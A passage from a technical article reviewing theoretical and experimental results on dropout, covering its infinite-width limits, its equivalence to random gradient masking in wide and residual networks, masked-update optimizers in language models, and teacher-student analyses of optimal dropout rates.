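The masked output varies less as the width grows because it averages over more units. The effect of masking on a unit's update does not average out, since each unit either stays where it is or takes a step twice the usual size.

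### Five limits

Which effects of dropout survive at infinite width depends on how the learning rate τ and the keep probability q change with the width m. Chizat and colleagues sort the cases by two ratios. The update size, τ/q, is the effective learning rate of a kept unit. The thinness, 1/(mq), is one divided by the average number of kept units. For m = 4,000 and q = 1/2, a step keeps 2,000 units on average, so the thinness is 0.0005.

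Both ratios have to stay bounded. If the update size grows without limit, kept units take ever larger steps. If the thinness grows without limit, almost every step removes all units. That leaves the following cases, each with an example of a suitable scaling.

| Learning rate τ | Update size τ/q | Thinness 1/(mq) | Example | Surviving effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | → 0 | q = 1/2, τ = 0.25 | masking of the update |
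| → 0 | fixed | → 0 | q = τ = 1/√m | masking of the update |
| → 0 | → 0 | → 0 | q = 1/2, τ = 1/√m | none |
| → 0 | → 0 | fixed | q = 1/m, τ = 1/m² | penalty |
| → 0 | fixed | fixed | q = τ = 1/m | all three |

If the keep probability q stays fixed as the learning rate τ goes to zero, the effect of dropout disappears, because each unit takes very many tiny steps and the randomness in when it moves averages out. If q shrinks in proportion to τ, each unit instead makes rare, large jumps. The training time between jumps is random and averages τ/q, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by τ.

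The penalty remains only in the last two rows. For the thinness to stay above zero, the keep probability has to shrink like 1/m, and the learning rate then has to shrink at least as fast to keep the update size bounded. At m = 4,000 and q = 1/4,000, a step keeps one unit on average, and 37% of steps keep none. An update size of 0.5 would require τ = 0.000125, compared with 0.25 at q = 1/2, so the same training time would take 2,000 times as many steps. Chizat and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who wants the penalty add it directly to the loss.

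The last row is the only case they did not prove. In that case, the number of units kept per step approaches a Poisson distribution with a finite mean, so the prediction never settles to an average. They give an equation for the limit and an informal argument for it.

The first row covers the practical case, a fixed keep probability and learning rate. Here dropout provably becomes equivalent to random gradient masking. If two networks start from the same weights and use the same masks, but one applies them only to its updates, then after any fixed number of steps the difference between a given unit's weights in the two networks goes to zero as the width grows. At each step, the forward noise adds an error on the order of the square root of the thinness, about 0.02 at m = 4,000. The proof allows each step to magnify earlier differences by a constant factor, so the bound grows exponentially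 with the number of steps.

Random gradient masking adds no penalty, so in this limit dropout doesn't move the minima of the training loss. It can only affect how fast training reaches a minimum and which minimum it reaches. The network's predictions evolve deterministically, although individual units move at random. After ten steps at q = 1/2, units that began with identical weights have been updated anywhere from zero to ten times, but the share of units with each update history is predictable.

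### Why the exact penalty does not contradict this

The formula for the dropout penalty, λ times the sum of the squared contributions, holds at every width m. In this scaling each contribution is φⱼ/m, so the penalty equals λ/m times the average of φⱼ². In the example with 4,000 units, the penalty is 0.00025, while the squared error is 0.25. Dropout also divides the predictions of a linear network with one output by 1 + λ/m, which is 1.00025 in this example.

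A small penalty can still matter if training runs long enough, because there may be nothing to oppose it. It moves the weights at a rate of order λ/m, so its effect becomes noticeable after a training time of about m/λ. For m = 4,000, q = 1/2 and τ = 0.25, that is 16,000 steps. The theorem fixes the number of steps and then lets the width grow, so it does not cover this stage.

The result also depends on the size of the contributions. If they are ±1/√m with random signs, their squares add up to 1 at any width, so at q = 1/2 the masked output keeps a standard deviation of 1. The limit therefore doesn't apply to wide networks with outgoing weights of this size, such as those in Mianjy and Arora's convergence theorem.

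### Testing the effects separately

Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 4,000 ReLU units to tell the MNIST digits 4 and 7 apart, with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.4. They compared ordinary dropout and no dropout with three variants: masks in the forward pass only, masks on the updates only (random gradient masking), and separate masks for each. Random gradient masking did almost as well as dropout. Adding masks to the forward pass did not help, and sometimes hurt, unless they were the same masks as for the updates. Early in training, all the methods that masked the updates improved at the same speed, so masking the updates seems to account for dropout's faster start.

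The small remaining advantage of ordinary dropout must come from using the same masks twice, and so from the penalty. This is plausible even at this width, because the runs lasted 40,000 steps at τ = 0.25, a training time of 10,000, which is longer than the time m/λ of 6,000 at a dropout rate of 0.4. The comparison is rough because the experiment used the logistic loss, whose penalty weakens for confident predictions.

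The other experiment used 500 examples with 20 random features, labelled by a fixed network of 15 units. At widths up to 5,000, dropout at a rate of 0.3 stayed closer to random gradient masking than to ordinary gradient descent, especially in wide networks and early in training. But ordinary training and random gradient masking performed about equally well and both beat dropout, so the forward noise was harmful here even though it vanishes in the limit.

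Why masking updates should ever help is less clear. One possible benefit is that it allows some units to take very large steps. To second order, a step lowers the loss of an infinitely wide network if

τ(B + C/q) ≤ A.

A measures how fast the loss falls at first, B the curvature of the loss as a function of the output, and C the curvature of the single units' contributions. Experiments by others suggest that B is usually much larger than C. With A = B = 1 and C = 0.01, the largest safe learning rate is 0.99 in ordinary training without masks (q = 1) and 0.98 at q = 1/2, but in the second case the kept units move with an effective learning rate of 1.96. Single units can take steps this large because the output averages over all units. Larger steps alone don't explain better predictions on new data, though.

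### Residual networks

*Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (Maass and Chizat, 2026) extended the equivalence to deep networks. The residual networks in the paper have L layers with m units each, and every layer adds to its input the sum of its units' contributions, multiplied by 1/(Lm). The keep probability and the learning rate stay fixed.

They again compare dropout with random gradient masking from the same starting weights and with the same masks. With high probability, over a fixed number of steps, the largest difference between the two in any unit's weights or any layer's output is at most a constant times

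1/L + 1/√(Lm),

up to a logarithmic factor, provided that this bound is small enough. The signal passes through Lm small random contributions, and their fluctuations average out as in a single wide layer. The term 1/L comes from the method of proof, which compares both networks with an idealised network of continuous depth and adds the two errors. It may therefore overstate the actual difference.

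The theorem also covers masks that several units share, in which case the random part of the bound depends on the number of independent mask entries. For 64 layers of 1,024 units, the random part has the following size before multiplication by the unknown constant.

| Masks | Independent entries | Random part of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entry for every unit | 65,536 | 0.004 |
| One entry per layer (layer masking) | 64 | 0.125 |
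| Same mask in every layer | 1,024 | 0.064 |

As both depth and width grow, all three kinds of mask lead to the same predictions, whether training uses dropout or random gradient masking. Randomly skipping whole layers then has the same effect as removing single units with the same probability. Each unit still follows the same rule for when it moves, and the sharing of masks between units no longer affects the average. (The last kind of mask also requires that the depth not be too large compared with the width.)

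The experiments used networks with L layers of m units, with L and m each ranging from 8 to 1,024, again on the digits 4 and 7 and with half the units removed. After 50 steps, the difference between dropout and random gradient masking shrank like 1/√(Lm) when each layer had its own mask. It shrank only with depth under layer masking, and only with width when every layer used the same mask. Dropout and random gradient masking had nearly the same test loss, which differed from that of ordinary training. After 200 steps, still a very short training run, the difference followed these rates less closely, which is consistent with a bound that gets worse with time.

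The assumptions of both theorems exclude most networks in use. The theorem for one hidden layer requires the contribution φ and its derivatives to be bounded, which rules out ReLU units and smooth units whose outgoing weights can grow. The theorem for residual networks drops the bound on φ but requires φ and its derivative to change at most in proportion to changes in their arguments. A layer that multiplies one set of trained weights by the output of another set violates this condition, as do standard attention layers. Both papers argue that more technical proofs could relax these conditions. The theorems also assume a fixed training set and a fixed number of steps or training time, so they don't cover training until convergence.

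In real residual networks, people often also apply dropout to the layers that read the input and produce the output. These masks do not average out as the network grows, so Maass and Chizat's equivalence holds only if random gradient masking keeps them in the forward pass. The bound also doesn't show how it depends on D, the length of the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Maass and Chizat calculate, without a full proof, that its random part grows like √D. With D = 1,024, 64 layers and 4,096 units per layer, the random part is about 0.06 for separate masks but 4 for layer masking. The theorem therefore guarantees little for layer masking in networks of realistic shape.

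### Masked updates in language models

*On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (Joo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests random update masking at larger scale, on language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters trained on web text. At each step, its SkipUpdate method leaves each block of weights unchanged with probability one half and doubles the updates to the other blocks.

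The model with 130 million parameters had the following perplexities on held-out text (lower is better). RMSProp is a standard training algorithm that divides each derivative by its typical recent size, and SkipUpdate was applied on top of it.

| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| RMSProp | 22.64 |
| Muon, a more elaborate recent algorithm | 22.34 |
| SkipUpdate, whole blocks masked | 21.81 |
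| SkipUpdate, columns of weights masked | 21.78 |
| SkipUpdate, single weights masked | 21.73 |

The gain over RMSProp is about 4% and hardly depends on which weights share a mask entry. This resembles the result that mask variants behave alike in residual networks, although that theorem doesn't cover masks on single weights or algorithms like RMSProp.

The larger improvements that Joo and colleagues report come from a modified method, Magma, which also shrinks a block's updates when its current gradient disagrees with the average of recent ones. At 1 billion parameters, RMSProp with Magma reached a perplexity of 13.19, compared with 14.52 for Muon and 16.35 for Adam, the usual choice. It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to random masking. Magma did not improve an image classifier, ResNet-50. A later version of the paper, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in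 LLM Training*, reports that Magma improved results in 14 of 16 comparisons on standard language models.

Joo and colleagues explain the benefit of masking by the average loss after one step. Compared with the full update, masking changes it by approximately

(λ/2) · (sum over blocks of the curvature of the loss along the block's update),

where λ = 1 for q = 1/2. They interpret this as a penalty that steers training towards flat regions. However, the formula only says that a masked step does worse on average than a full one where the loss curves upwards. The algorithm does not choose its updates to make this term small. A drift towards flatter regions could build up over many steps, because later gradients come from randomly displaced weights, but the one-step formula doesn't prove that.

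These results are hard to reconcile with the finding by Liu and colleagues that dropout makes language models worse when training passes over the data once. If dropout and random gradient masking were equivalent in these networks, they should either both help or both hurt. Maass and Chizat suggest that the forward noise and the penalty may still be large enough to make the models worse. The algorithms also differ in that dropout's masked gradients enter the running averages kept by Adam and RMSProp, while SkipUpdate computes these averages from complete gradients. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods in the same large language model, which would be the most direct test.

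### Few hidden units and very many inputs

The results change if the input dimension grows instead of the network. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, studied networks with a few hidden units and N independent, normally distributed inputs as N goes to infinity. A fixed "teacher" network with M hidden units produces the labels, with added noise of variance σ², and a "student" network with m hidden units is trained on them. All outgoing weights are 1, and each training step uses one new example.

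With only a few hidden units, the forward noise never averages out, so dropout does not reduce to random gradient masking, but one can still calculate the learning curves exactly. The error on new data depends only on the lengths of the students' weight vectors and the angles they form with each other and with the teacher's vectors. For two student units and one teacher unit, these are five numbers. If the number of steps grows in proportion to N, these numbers lose their random fluctuations and follow differential equations. A single simulated run with N = 50,000 closely matched the solution.

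Mori and Mignacco use the equations to show how dropout can limit the damage from label noise. Each student vector has a part along the teacher's vector and a random part from the examples it has seen. Without dropout, both units learn from the same noisy examples, so their random parts are similar and add up in the output. Dropout sometimes trains one unit without the other, which makes their random parts less correlated. At the start of training from zero weights, this correlation is exactly q. Dropout also slows learning of the part along the teacher's vector, so the two effects compete.

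For this early phase, Mori and Mignacco derive the keep probability that lowers the error fastest. With two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate η of 1, their formula gives:

| Label noise σ² | Best keep probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.34 |

The best dropout rate thus rises with the noise. But a smaller learning rate can do the same job. Their masks leave the kept units unscaled and multiply the output by q for prediction, so the full network's output changes at a speed proportional to e = ηq². In terms of e, the early change in the error is proportional to

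(M/3 + σ²) · e² · (m − 1 + 1/q) − M · e.

(The paper prints two exponents of q in this expression swapped, but its formula for the best keep probability is correct.) For a given speed e, the error falls fastest when q = 1. Dropout helps at this stage only by lowering a learning rate that is too high. With the usual factor 1/q in the masks, e would be η, and dropout could only slow the early progress.

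For σ² = 1 and η = 1, the error rises without dropout and falls slowly with q = 0.34. Lowering η to 0.19 without dropout makes the error fall about twice as fast as it does with dropout at η = 1. Mori and Mignacco reach the same conclusion by optimising both settings together.

Later in training, the student reaches a plateau where each of its units resembles all the teacher's units equally. For small learning rates, some dropout can lower the error on this plateau even without label noise. With many student units, the best keep probability is 11/12, or about 0.92, but the gain is modest. Label noise lowers the best keep probability further. For two student units and one teacher unit, this probability is approximately 0.931 + η(0.023 − 6.445σ²), or 0.87 at η = 0.01 and σ² = 1.

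Strong dropout can also prevent the student from leaving the plateau. Normally its units eventually specialise, each matching a different teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco found that, with equally many student and teacher units and a small learning rate, the units never specialise below a critical keep probability. The best keep probability depends on the noise and the length of training. In a network with two student units and one teacher unit at η = 0.1, little or no dropout was best when the labels had little noise. With σ = 1, a keep probability of 0.7 gave a lower error than 0.96, even though the units could specialise only at 0.96. With σ = 0.7, stronger dropout was better in short runs and weaker dropout in long ones.

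Because of this dependence on time, a constant dropout rate need not be best. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, computed the schedule that minimises the final error in the same model, with two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate of 1. The schedule uses no dropout at first, while both student units quickly align with the teacher, and then gradually increases the dropout rate. With noisier labels, dropout starts earlier and increases faster. The schedule is optimal only for this fixed learning rate. The model uses a new example at every step, so it also leaves out overfitting to a reused training set.
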